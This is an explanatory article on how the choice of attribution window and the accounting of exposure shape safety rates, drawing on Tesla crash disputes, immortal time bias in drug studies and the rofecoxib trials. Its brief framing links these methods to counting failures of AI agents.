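# How exposure windows decide which AI agent failures get counted

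## What an attribution window is and why the choice changes a safety rate

An attribution window is the period before a harmful event in which a system must have been active for the event to be attributed to it. Anyone who publishes a safety rate for a system that people can switch off has to choose a window, whether or not they state it. Drug researchers face this choice when a patient falls ill after stopping a medicine, and crash investigators face it when a driver takes the wheel just before an impact. AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on their own. The choice now arises for them too, because an agent has often finished its work, or passed it to a person, before anyone notices the damage.

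Suppose a car's driver-assistance system hands control back to the driver two seconds before the car hits a barrier, when the crash may already be unavoidable. The crash counts as the driver's failure if we consider only who was driving at impact, but as the system's if the attribution window reaches back five seconds.

A dispute of this kind followed a crash in Houston on 18 August 2025, when a Tesla Cybertruck failed to follow a right-hand curve and struck a concrete barrier on an overpass. According to Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash*, Elon Musk wrote that the logs showed the driver disengaging the system four seconds before the crash. Her lawyer agrees that she disengaged it, but says she did so because it was already failing to take the curve. In Fox Business' *Video shows Cybertruck nearly drive mom and baby off overpass*, he says it was then too late for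 any intervention to work. Electrek openly takes the driver's side, but both sides accept that a human had control at impact and disagree about which moment matters.

The Houston truck ran a Level 2 system, which controls both steering and speed while a human driver continuously supervises, according to *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024). A driverless system does all the driving, with no human driver in the vehicle. The advice on crash comparisons in *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) is for driverless systems and leaves aside the complications of having a human in the loop.

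### Events, exposure and three lengths of time

An event is whatever harm the count is about: a crash, say, or an infection. Exposure is the amount of opportunity the system had to cause one, in miles, hours, sessions or tasks. Events divided by exposure give a rate. Epidemiologists do this with people and time. Columbia University's *Incidence Rate* defines that quantity as the number of new cases over the total time people spent under observation, so a patient who leaves a study after two months contributes two months and no more. The rate ratio then compares two groups:

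rate ratio = (system's events ÷ system's exposure) ÷ (comparison events ÷ comparison exposure)

A value below 1 favours the system. Four numbers go into the formula, and the choice of window can change every one of them.

A hand-over is the passing of control from the system to a person, whoever starts it. In cars, people also call it a disengagement. Several lengths of time matter after a hand-over, and they are easy to confuse. The attribution window runs backwards from the event, and someone chooses its length. The follow-up period runs forwards from an action, for as long as someone keeps looking for harm the action caused. The carry-over period is the actual length of time after a system or drug stops during which its effects can still cause the event.

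Carry-over can last much longer than use. In *Serious Infection Following Anti–Tumor Necrosis Factor α Therapy*, Dixon, Symmons and colleagues (2007) mention rituximab, which patients with rheumatoid arthritis receive in two infusions two weeks apart and which keeps working for roughly 6 to 12 months. They ask when such a patient is "receiving" the treatment, which is hard to answer except by convention. A window shorter than the carry-over period misses harm that the drug did, while a longer one picks up harm from other causes. If follow-up ends too early, nobody records the event, so no choice of window can count it.

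### What the count is for

The right window length depends on what the count is for. A long window suits an engineer or regulator looking for defects, because they want to miss as few as possible and a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to read a report. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asks for reports of crashes in which the driving automation system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. It uses the reports to pick out crashes that warrant follow-up, which doesn't require a denominator.

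Comparing risk between two groups requires exposure data and the same rule for both. NHTSA's order did not require manufacturers to report automated mileage, and without miles or hours, as Goodall points out, researchers cannot calculate crash rates from its data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people make the same mistake across deployed AI systems when they collect incident reports for monitoring and then use them for comparison. It recommends starting from the claim one wants to make and working back to the evidence that claim requires. It is a position paper with no new measurements, but the need for a denominator follows from simple arithmetic.

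Assigning blame is a separate question, and an attribution window is a poor tool for it. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a woman inside. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was going more than 70 mph where the limit is 30. The driver, who told police the car was on Autopilot, faces a manslaughter charge, according to Global News' *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says* (2026). ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026) reports that the victim's family is suing both Tesla and the driver.

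A window of zero seconds counts the Katy crash against the system (if an overridden system still counts as active) but not the Houston crash. A window of five seconds counts both. Yet the data recovered in Katy point to the driver's foot, while the Houston complaint alleges that the software had already missed the curve. No window length would attribute the Houston crash to the system and the Katy crash to the driver. That requires looking at what the system and the driver each did.

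### Seventy invented crashes

A made-up example shows how the window changes a rate. A fleet drives 100 million miles under automation and 100 million under manual control, and has 70 crashes. The system was active at impact in 12 of them. Another 6 happened within 5 seconds after a hand-over, 3 happened between 5 and 30 seconds after one, and 4 happened more than 30 seconds after one, during a trip that had used automation. The other 45 happened in trips with no automation.

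| Attribution window | Crashes counted as automated | Crashes counted as manual | Automated / manual miles (millions) | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero seconds (state at impact) | 12 | 58 | 100 / 100 | 0.21 |
| 5 seconds | 18 | 52 | 100 / 100 | 0.35 |
| 30 seconds | 21 | 49 | 100 / 100 | 0.43 |
| Whole trip, miles left in place | 25 | 45 | 100 / 100 | 0.56 |
| Whole trip, miles moved too | 25 | 45 | 140 / 60 | 0.24 |

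The first four rows differ only in which column the crashes are counted in. The driving is the same in all four, but automation's crash rate goes from about a fifth of the manual rate to more than half of it.

The fourth row is mistaken, though, because it counts crashes by trip but miles by who was driving. If a crash in the manual part of a mixed trip belongs to the automated group, then so do all the manual miles of mixed trips. If there are 40 million of those miles, the automated group has 25 crashes in 140 million miles, the manual group has 45 in 60 million, and the ratio is (25/140) ÷ (45/60), or 0.24. The same rule has to assign both crashes and miles. Reassigning only the crashes, as the fourth row does, makes the system look worse than the rule implies, and reassigning only the miles makes it look better.

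The 0.24 is close to the 0.21 in the first row only because the mixed trips happen to include 40 million manual miles, so it doesn't show that the window hardly matters. The 0.21 also compares stretches of driving, while the 0.24 compares trips that used automation with trips that did not. Drivers may well choose automation for long motorway journeys, which are safer per mile whoever drives, and Scanlon and colleagues list road type among the differences that a fair comparison must deal with. There is some sign of this in the manual miles of the mixed trips, which had 13 crashes in 40 million miles, or about 0.33 per million, against 0.75 per million in the trips without automation.

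Some of the 40 million miles came before the driver first switched the automation on. A crash during those miles would normally have ended the trip and left it in the other group. The miles are therefore immortal time, which is exposure in which the event can't occur because of how the groups are formed. If they make up half of the 40 million and are moved back to the manual side, the ratio becomes (25/120) ÷ (45/80), or 0.37.

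The correction is smaller for short windows. At 60 mph, a car covers a twelfth of a mile in five seconds and half a mile in thirty. With 10 million hand-overs, the correction would move about 0.8 million miles under the five-second window and 5 million under the thirty-second one, changing the ratios from 0.35 to 0.34 and from 0.43 to 0.39. An uncorrected denominator therefore matters little when the window is short, but it does matter when the window covers a whole trip or task.

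Dixon and colleagues did the same exercise with real patients. They followed 8,659 people in Britain who took anti-TNF drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, which block a protein involved in defence against infection, and compared them with 2,170 people on older drugs. Counting only infections during treatment, they found 737 in 13,277 person-years. Adding the 90 days after treatment gave 842 in 13,823, and counting everything after the first dose gave 975 in 15,420. The rate ratio, adjusted for age, severity of disease and other differences, rose from 1.22 to 1.30 to 1.35. All three confidence intervals include 1, so the study does not settle whether the drugs raise the overall risk. The study correctly added person-years as well as infections each time it widened the window. If it had divided all 975 infections by only the 13,277 person-years of treatment, the rate would have been 73.4 per 1,000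 person-years instead of 63.2.

### Errors that the outcome causes

Exposure misclassification means putting events or time in the wrong group, such as recording automated driving as manual. How much it distorts a safety rate depends on whether the error is related to the outcome.

If a faulty logger swaps the labels on a random 10% of all driving, crashes included, the crash counts change. The true zero-second count is 12 automated crashes and 58 manual ones. After the swap, the automated column holds 90% of its own 12 crashes and 10% of the other 58, which makes 16.6, and the manual column holds 53.4. The miles stay at 100 million each, because equal amounts cross in both directions. The ratio moves from 0.21 to 0.31, closer to 1. Epidemiologists call this non-differential misclassification, and the textbook rule in UNC Department of Epidemiology's *ERIC Notebook Series* (2015) is that,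 with two categories, it biases a ratio towards no effect. However, Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) warn in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that non-differential error alone does not guarantee that direction. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) distinguish the chance of a mislabel from the mislabels that actually occur in one data set, which can be uneven even when the chances are equal. Still, random mislabelling mostly makes a difference look smaller, and someone who knows the error rate can largely correct for it.

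A driver grabs the wheel because a crash is coming, so the approaching crash affects whether it is labelled as automated or human driving. In the invented fleet, 6 crashes fall in the 0.8 million miles just after hand-over, a rate of about 7 per million, against 0.12 per million while the system is active. This need not mean that people drive badly in those seconds, since they take over when things are already going wrong. A zero-second window removes 6 of 18 crashes from the automated count but almost none of the miles, so the ratio falls from 0.34 to 0.21. This error exaggerates the system's advantage, and doubling the mileage would only give the same wrong figure with a narrower margin.

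The arthritis study offers a close medical parallel in patients who received infliximab, an anti-TNF drug, by infusions several weeks apart. For about 90% of these patients, the clinical records gave the last infusion as the date of stopping. But an infection caused by the drug usually appears some time after an infusion, and is often why the patient doesn't get another. Using the last infusion as the stop date gave an infection rate of 49.0 per 1,000 person-years, while using the first missed dose gave 63.0.

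A wider window does not fully solve this problem. In the 90 days after patients stopped treatment, the infection rate was 2.5 to 3.3 times the rate during treatment, depending on the drug. If the drug were the cause, we would expect the rate to fall as the drug wore off. Dixon and colleagues went through the case histories and found that the infection was usually connected with the reason for stopping. Sometimes doctors had stopped the drug because of early symptoms of an infection that they diagnosed only later, and the longer window correctly counts those cases. In other cases they had stopped it because of upcoming surgery, which carries its own risk of infection, and the longer window wrongly attributes infections from the surgery to the drug. A longer window would make the same mistake with a driving system if a driver switched it off and, twenty seconds later, ran a red light for reasons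 unrelated to the system.

Drug researchers have responded with a disclosure rule. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* (Langan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) asks researchers to describe the window in which a patient counts as exposed and explain why they chose it. It also asks them to justify how they attribute events to current or past use, and to discuss "sick stopper" effects where these could explain the result. Disclosure lets a reader recalculate with another window, though it doesn't make the original one correct.

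Some evidence never reaches a data set, however long the window. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined 145 crashes of supervised test vehicles in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022. In 18% of them, about 26 crashes, the system had been disengaged right before the crash. A rule that counts only crashes in which the system was engaged at impact would have excluded all of these. The study also notes that when a safety driver took over and prevented a crash, there was no crash report. A crash rate for a supervised system therefore reflects the performance of both the software and the safety driver.

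## Heart transplants and statins: how immortal time makes a treatment look effective

In the invented fleet, crediting automation with the immortal miles before drivers first switched it on lowered the rate ratio from 0.37 to 0.24. Doctors faced the same problem in the early years of heart transplants.

Patients who entered Stanford University's heart transplant programme first joined a waiting list. Some received a donor heart, and others died before one became available. The Stanford data that statisticians still use cover 103 patients, of whom 69 had the operation. Measured from the day they joined the list, patients who had a transplant lived longer than those who did not. But Wang, Peduzzi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Statistical Methods for Accommodating Immortal Time* that the main reason candidates went without a transplant was that they died too soon to get one.

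In 1972, the statistician Mitchell Gail pointed out a flaw in the evidence that heart transplants prolong life. Patients had to survive the wait for a heart to enter the transplant group, and the comparison counted the wait as part of that group's survival time. Patients who died early on the list all went into the other group, so even an operation that did nothing would have looked beneficial. Statisticians soon reanalysed the Stanford data, counting the wait as time without a transplant, and did not find enough evidence to say that the operation prolonged life.

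### Misclassifying the wait and excluding it

The error came back when researchers began using large prescription databases to study drugs. Suissa (2008), in *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology*, reviewed several studies in which ordinary medicines appeared to be extremely effective, and found immortal time in all of them. He sorted the designs by whether follow-up starts at a calendar date, a medical event, or a first prescription.

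If researchers follow people from the start of flu season but classify them as vaccinated or unvaccinated only at the end, anyone vaccinated in December must have been alive in October and November. Follow-up also commonly starts at hospital discharge, as in studies of inhaled corticosteroids for chronic lung disease. These studies counted patients as treated if they filled a prescription within 90 days of discharge, and as untreated if they died or returned to hospital before filling one. According to Catalog of Bias' *Immortal time bias*, the original analysis gave a rate ratio of 0.66, which rose to 0.79 when Suissa counted the time before the prescription as untreated. Customer-service logs can also contain immortal time, because a conversation can reach a person only if the customer has not already abandoned it.

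Starting follow-up at the first prescription doesn't necessarily prevent the bias. *Problem of immortal time bias in cohort studies* (Lévesque, Hanley and colleagues, 2010) describes a study that compared corticosteroid users with users of bronchodilators, which open the airways. The researchers identified the corticosteroid users first and followed them from their first corticosteroid prescription. Many had already survived for some time on a bronchodilator, but the comparison left that time out. Corticosteroids seemed to reduce deaths by 38 to 52%, but the benefit disappeared in an analysis that included the missing time.

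The lung studies that began at discharge misclassified immortal time, but the bronchodilator comparison excluded it. An example shows how much each error matters. Suppose a drug has no effect, and there are 20 events in 200 person-years of use and 40 in 400 person-years without it, so both rates are 0.1 per person-year. Now suppose 100 of the 400 unexposed years belong to people who were waiting to start the drug.

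| What happens to the 100 waiting years | Exposed events / years | Unexposed events / years | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as unexposed (correct) | 20 / 200 | 40 / 400 | 1.00 |
| Excluded | 20 / 200 | 40 / 300 | 0.75 |
| Counted as exposed | 20 / 300 | 40 / 300 | 0.50 |

No events move, because nobody who had an event while waiting could have become a user. Excluding the waiting years leaves the users' rate correct but makes the non-users' rate too high. Misclassifying them does that and also makes the users' rate too low. In general, if E is the true exposed time, U the true unexposed time and m the immortal time moved from one to the other:

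biased ratio = true ratio × E/(E + m) × (U − m)/U

With the numbers above, this is 1 × 200/300 × 300/400, or 0.5. The error halves the ratio, so a drug that doubles the risk would look harmless. If the researchers exclude the time instead, the 200/300 drops out. Both fractions are always below 1, so the error always favours the treatment.

The bias grows as the wait for treatment gets longer relative to the time on treatment. Suissa also found that it is larger when the risk of the event falls over time. Risk usually falls this way after a heart attack or an operation, so the period people must survive to count as treated is also the most dangerous.

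The bias also depends on the share of people who eventually start treatment, especially when researchers exclude the time before they start. In *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control*, Morita, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) worked through a case with two periods, a constant risk and a treatment that has no effect, which some people start in the second period. Excluding those people's first period gives a hazard ratio of 0.9 if a tenth of people start treatment and 0.5 if half do. (A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur among those who have not yet had one.) Misclassifying that period as treated time gives a hazard ratio of zero in that period however few people start, because no one who later starts treatment can have had an event in it.

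Their real data fit this. Among 148,118 people on statins in Japan, only about 2% ever added a fibrate, another drug for blood fats. The hazard ratio for heart attack or stroke was 0.83 when the researchers counted fibrate users' time before starting the drug as treatment, 1.13 when they left that time out, and 1.18 when they started each user and a matched non-user at the same point. Because so few people added a fibrate, leaving the time out biased the result only slightly, but counting it as treatment reversed the apparent effect.

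Hernán, Sterne and colleagues (2025), in *A structural description of biases that generate immortal time*, object to the name "immortal time bias" because it suggests that the time itself causes the bias. They argue that the bias comes from selecting people, or assigning them to groups, using information from after follow-up starts. The table supports this, at least for exclusion. The useless drug appears to prevent 50% of events when the 100 years count as exposed, and it still appears to prevent 25% when those years are deleted.

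### Statins and the progression of diabetes

Lévesque and colleagues tested how large the error could be by repeating a published study. That study had reported that people with diabetes who took statins for a year or more were 26% less likely to need insulin, which is a sign that the disease has progressed. The result was surprising because people whose diabetes is getting worse are more likely to develop heart disease and therefore to receive statins. One would expect statin users to need insulin more often, even if the drug had no effect on diabetes.

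They used the same health databases from Saskatchewan and followed 11,661 people from their first prescription of an oral diabetes drug. Of these, 532 met the definition of a statin user, which required at least a year between the first and last statin prescriptions. The original method counted all of a user's follow-up as treated. Statin users had 3,221 person-years of follow-up under this method, but 2,174 of those came before they had met the definition.

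Counted that way, the adjusted hazard ratio was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.95). When Lévesque and colleagues counted people as untreated until they had completed the year of use, it was 1.97 (1.53 to 2.52). They also corrected the error in stages. Counting the first six months as untreated, since the design ruled out statins in that period, raised the ratio to 0.82. Adding the time from then until the first statin prescription raised it to 1.37, and adding the year needed to qualify as a user raised it to 1.97.

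The formula reproduces the crude figures, before adjustment for patients' characteristics. The corrected crude ratio was 2.68. Users were actually treated for only 1,047 of their 3,221 years, so the first factor is 0.33. The cohort had about 56,000 untreated person-years, so the second factor is about 0.96. Multiplying 2.68 by both factors gives 0.84, the ratio from the original method.

Lévesque and colleagues caution against reading the 1.97 as evidence that statins make diabetes worse, because sicker patients were still more likely to get statins. Their check on two other groups of drugs, anti-inflammatory painkillers and drugs that suppress stomach acid, is better evidence that the original benefit was an artefact. Neither group has a known benefit for diabetes, but both appeared protective under the original method. This apparent protection disappeared after the correction.

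### Unequal windows in case-control studies

In a case-control study, researchers take people who have a disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls), and check whether each person was exposed to a drug in the past. The result is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of exposure in the two groups and, with suitable sampling of controls, estimates the rate ratio. The past period they search is much like an attribution window, and it has to be equally long for both groups.

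A study of American veterans broke this rule and found that statins cut the risk of lung cancer by 45%. It searched the records of patients with lung cancer up to their diagnosis, but searched the controls' records up to the end of the study, so the controls had more time to receive a statin prescription. Suissa, Dell'Aniello and colleagues (2011), in *Time-window bias in case-control studies*, reproduced the design with British records of 365,467 patients, 1,786 of whom developed lung cancer.

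The average window was 2.28 years for cases and 2.96 years for controls, and 14.8% of cases and 20.8% of controls had taken a statin. After adjustment for smoking, age and other differences, the odds ratio was 0.62 (0.55 to 0.71). The researchers then drew controls at random from all the days on which patients were under observation, and searched each record only up to the chosen day. This reduced the controls' average window to 2.14 years and the share who had taken a statin to 13.6%, and the odds ratio became 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). A separate analysis of the whole cohort, with time correctly divided, gave a ratio of 1.02.

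Eight extra months of searching had made a large benefit appear where there was none. A car maker could make automation look safer in the same way, by checking for its use only in the last thirty seconds before each crash but across the whole trip for drives that ended safely.

### Letting exposure change over time

The most direct remedy is to count each person as untreated until treatment starts and as treated afterwards, as Lévesque and colleagues did in their correction. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that this approach and a sequence of emulated trials both tended to give unbiased estimates, while several other methods could be badly wrong.

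A useless drug can look effective even when all the time is in the right column. Suppose nobody starts the drug during the first year after a heart attack, when there are 200 deaths in 1,000 person-years. Later the risk falls for everyone, and there are 20 deaths in 400 treated person-years and 20 in 400 untreated ones. The totals give a treated rate of 20/400 and an untreated rate of 220/1,400, for a ratio of 0.32. The ratio is wrong because only the untreated column includes the dangerous first year.

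A simple Poisson regression, which models the number of events per unit of time, makes this mistake if it assumes a constant rate. *The hazard of using the Poisson model to cope with immortal time* measured the error in simulations of a treatment with a true risk ratio of 0.75. The estimate was 0.51 when the risk declined over time and 1.08 when it increased. Steeper trends gave 0.22 and 1.61, respectively. In Italian data on antibiotics late in pregnancy, where the outcomes cluster at the end of follow-up, the Poisson model showed a 57% higher risk of low birth weight, while a Cox model showed an 11% higher risk.

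The Cox model does better because, at each event, it compares people who have been observed for the same length of time. Researchers can also keep the Poisson model and split the follow-up into intervals short enough that the risk is roughly constant within each.

Neither solution accounts for why people start treatment when they do. In *Debiased inference for stochastic treatment interventions with survival outcomes*, Martinussen, Knudsen and Rytgaard (2026) give an example in which unrecorded frailty makes patients more likely both to die while waiting and to get treatment early. Treatment then keeps removing the frailest patients from the waiting group, so the death rate among those still waiting is lower than it would be if nobody were treated. Similarly, if drivers take over whenever the road looks difficult, the miles on the automation's record are easier than the road as a whole.

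### Landmark analysis

Another remedy is to choose a fixed moment, the landmark, and start everyone's follow-up there. People on treatment at the landmark form the treated group, and everyone else forms the comparison group. Researchers leave out anyone who had the event earlier and ignore later changes in treatment. One study of statins after a heart attack classified patients by what they had taken in the 90 days after discharge and counted outcomes only from day 90.

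This removes the immortal time, since nobody's group depends on what happens after the landmark, but it discards a lot of information. Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with eight imaginary patients, three of whom get treatment at some point. With a landmark at six months, only one of the three counts as treated. Another has not started treatment yet and goes into the comparison group, and the analysis excludes the third, who has already had the event.

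The result also applies only to people who reach the landmark. *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection* notes that this is awkward when doctors must decide on treatment much earlier, as with antibiotics. An early landmark puts many people who start treatment later in the comparison group, while a late one excludes more events. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* advises choosing a time that matters clinically, so a landmark that suits one study may not suit another.

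### Emulating a trial

Randomised trials avoid immortal time without special statistics because patients become eligible, receive an assignment and enter follow-up at essentially the same moment. In *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) propose that researchers working with existing records first describe the trial they would have liked to run, then align eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up in the data.

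Their example is aspirin after surgery for colon cancer. If the aspirin group includes only people who filled at least three prescriptions, which takes a year, everyone in the group has survived that year. In a real trial, a patient assigned to aspirin who died in the second month would still count in the aspirin group. An emulation has to assign each person to a group based on what the records show at the start.

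Sometimes researchers can't tell from the records at the start which group a patient belongs in. On the day of a lung cancer diagnosis, for example, nobody knows which patients will have surgery within six months. One solution is to copy every patient's record and put one copy in each group. Researchers remove the copy in the "no surgery" group if the patient has an operation, and remove the copy in the "surgery within six months" group at six months if the patient has not had one. A patient who dies in the second month without surgery therefore counts as a death in both groups, not just in the "no surgery" group. Because the reasons for removing a copy may be related to the patient's chances of survival, researchers give extra weight to similar patients who remain.

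Another solution is to start a new emulated trial every week or month, compare the people who begin treatment in that period with eligible people who do not, and pool the results. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method gave a hazard ratio of 1.02 for statins and cancer, in line with randomised trials. It also describes a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which the estimate was 0.56 with immortal time and 1.12 with an emulated trial. The second estimate was compatible with the actual trial.

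Such agreement is good evidence that bad timing, rather than some unmeasured difference between patients, caused much of the original error in these cases, but the same may not be true elsewhere. Hansford and colleagues stress that emulation doesn't fix confounding or measurement error, which need other methods. Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, argues that other observational designs can be more valid in some situations. Still, timing errors are common enough to be worth fixing first. Hansford and colleagues cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned start.

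Aligning the start also doesn't settle what to do when treatment ends. To estimate the effect of taking aspirin continuously, Hernán and colleagues would remove people from the analysis when they stop taking it, and weight the remaining data to make up for their absence. If a drug causes early symptoms that lead a patient to stop, and nobody records the symptoms, the weights can't account for them and the illness that follows goes uncounted. In the trials of the painkiller rofecoxib, researchers had to decide how to handle events after a patient's last dose.

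## Rofecoxib trials: events after the last dose

Rofecoxib is a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx until September 2004, when a trial called APPROVe linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The trial assigned patients to rofecoxib or a placebo at random and followed everyone from that point, which avoided immortal time. But it counted cardiovascular events only during treatment and for 14 days after the last dose, and more than a quarter of the patients stopped early.

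An on-treatment analysis counts only events that happen while people are taking the drug or within a set margin afterward, such as 14 days. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every event in the group assigned to the drug, whether or not people kept taking it.

### The first 18 months of APPROVe

Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, tested whether three years of rofecoxib would stop bowel polyps from coming back. They gave rofecoxib to 1,287 people and a placebo to 1,299. An outside committee confirmed thrombotic events (those caused by blood clots, including heart attacks and most strokes) in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

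In the first 18 months there were 22 events on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo. In the second 18 months there were 24 on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo. The article concluded that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months, and Merck used this conclusion in court against people who had taken the drug for less time.

By month 18, 298 of the rofecoxib patients and 220 of the placebo patients were no longer being counted, mostly because they had stopped treatment. Side effects were the main reason for stopping. High blood pressure, which makes heart attacks and strokes more likely, led 25 people to stop rofecoxib and 7 to stop the placebo. The people who left the rofecoxib group may therefore have been at higher risk than those who stayed.

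The statistician Stephen Lagakos examined this problem in 2006 for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial. HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study* quotes his warning that early stopping "may have biased" both the relative risk and the Kaplan-Meier curves, which estimate the share of a group that has had an event by each date. These estimates are reliable only if people who drop out of the count would have had the same risk as those who remain.

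Suppose 1,000 people take a drug, and 900 of them have a 1% chance of a heart attack over the next six months. In the other 100, the drug has raised the chance to 10%. Those 100 stop taking it because it also gives them headaches, but their risk stays high. An intention-to-treat analysis finds 9 + 10 = 19 heart attacks in 1,000 people. An on-treatment analysis that drops the 100 finds 9 in 900, which is the 1% we would expect without the drug. The on-treatment analysis therefore shows no effect, even though the drug has nearly doubled the number of heart attacks, from 10 to 19.

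We can't tell from the on-treatment data how much of this happened in APPROVe. Bresalier and colleagues found that adjusting for blood pressure only changed the relative risk from 1.92 to 1.87, but that analysis also left out events after people stopped treatment. Lagakos, quoted in Physician's First Watch (2006), concluded only that the data could not show that a course shorter than 18 months was safe.

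The journal also corrected a separate error in the article, whose test for whether the relative risk changed over time had used a different time scale from the one described. It withdrew the statement that event rates were similar in the first 18 months. Two of the investigators explained in a letter that the original analysis had left out events more than two weeks after people stopped treatment. According to HealthDay's *Journal Corrects Vioxx Article to Reflect Short-Term Heart Risk* (2006), adding those events suggested that the risk might begin to rise after four to six months. There were too few early events for the difference to be statistically significant, and Merck still maintained that the risk began after 18 months.

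### Was 14 days long enough?

A short margin has a reasonable pharmacological basis. Rofecoxib has a half-life of about 17 hours, so after 14 days only about a millionth of the last dose is left. If the drug does harm only while it is in the blood, 14 days is more than enough, and later events only add noise. The investigators also pointed out that they had not begun to compile the later data when they published.

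In the year after treatment ended, 28 people who had taken rofecoxib had a cardiovascular event, compared with 16 who had taken the placebo. The Los Angeles Times article *Merck Touts New Vioxx Study* reports that Merck called this insufficient to conclude that the risk continued after people stopped taking the drug. Merck's general counsel went further and said the data gave no valid basis for claims from people who fell ill after stopping.

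The first statement is fair, but the second doesn't follow from it. If the two groups had about the same amount of follow-up, 28 against 16 is a ratio of 1.75, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.95 to 3.2. That interval is compatible with no remaining risk and with a risk as large as the one during treatment.

Baron and colleagues (2008), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, tried to follow all the APPROVe patients for at least a year after they stopped treatment, and obtained cardiovascular data for 84% of them. They focused on a combined outcome of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular, haemorrhagic or unknown causes. The rofecoxib group had 59 cases and the placebo group had 34, for a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73) that did not change substantially over time.

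The increase in the first year after stopping was not significant by itself. Baron and colleagues say their data fit an early rise in risk that lasts for about a year after treatment, but they caution, as quoted in MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*, that the numbers are too small to say in detail when the risk begins and ends. The follow-up therefore weakens the case for an 18-month delay but leaves uncertain how long the harm lasts.

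### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck also tested whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares the deaths Merck reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with Merck's internal analyses. Kronmal obtained the documents while working for a plaintiff's lawyer in a lawsuit over the drug, so he was not neutral, but the counts come from Merck's own files.

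Trial 091 followed 692 people with Alzheimer's disease for a year. Trial 078 followed 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment for up to four years. The table gives deaths on rofecoxib first and deaths on placebo second. Across the two trials, the rofecoxib and placebo groups had about 1,070 people each.

| Count | Trial 091 | Trial 078 | Both trials | Ratio of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 / 8 | 15 / 9 | 29 / 17 | 1.7 |
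| Merck's internal intention-to-treat analysis, April 2001 | 13 / 3 | 21 / 9 | 34 / 12 | 2.8 |
| Psaty and Kronmal's intention-to-treat analysis of all the data | – | – | 57 / 29 | 2.0 |

In April, Merck's statistician found a hazard ratio of 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77) after adjusting for age and sex. Three months later, the company told the FDA that it had not identified a specific increased risk in its review of the deaths.

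The July report used a different window for each trial. For trial 078, it counted deaths during treatment and the 14 days afterwards. Compared with the April figures, this window removed six deaths from the rofecoxib group and none from the placebo group. For trial 091, it counted deaths during the year of the study and the three months afterwards, which added one rofecoxib death and five placebo deaths. Both windows made the drug look safer, although one was shorter than the trial and the other was longer. Anyone who saw only the combined totals of 29 and 17 deaths could not have noticed this.

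The risk could also appear in an on-treatment analysis. Slides that Merck prepared for an internal meeting in November 2001 combined these two trials with a third. The relative risk of death was 2.43 in the on-treatment analysis and 2.56 in the intention-to-treat analysis, which was more precise because it included more deaths.

In December 2001 the FDA asked Merck about the excess deaths in trial 091 and whether it was ethical to continue trial 078. Merck replied that the differences were small and most consistent with chance. Trial 078 had no independent safety board monitoring it, and it continued for about two years after the internal analysis of April 2001. During that time another 20 people died in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group. When Psaty and Kronmal published their article, Merck said there was still no suggestion that the drug had caused the deaths, according to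 CNBC.

The causes of death are evidence against chance. Over the full length of both trials, 21 people assigned to rofecoxib and 6 assigned to placebo died of heart disease, while cancer deaths were nearly equal at 12 and 11. *Under-reporting of cardiovascular events in the rofecoxib Alzheimer disease studies* reanalysed all three trials by intention to treat and also found that the risk of death from cardiovascular thrombosis was more than three times as high with rofecoxib.

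Many of the deaths in trial 078 came long after patients stopped treatment. In the published results, 24 patients in the rofecoxib group and 15 in the placebo group died within the 14-day limit, and another 17 and 5 died after it. Twelve of the later deaths, 11 of them in the rofecoxib group, came more than 48 weeks after the last dose. *Cardiovascular risk of rofecoxib persists after discontinuation* (BMJ, 2011) describes a similar pattern for clotting events in the same trial, with 22 among patients who had stopped rofecoxib and 6 among those who had stopped placebo.

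Randomisation makes the two groups comparable only as wholes, so these figures don't directly measure carry-over, the period in which a drug can still cause harm after someone stops taking it. People who stop a drug because it raises their blood pressure may differ from people who stop a placebo because it does nothing for them, and a comparison of the two also reflects any such difference. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping everyone in their original group for the whole trial.

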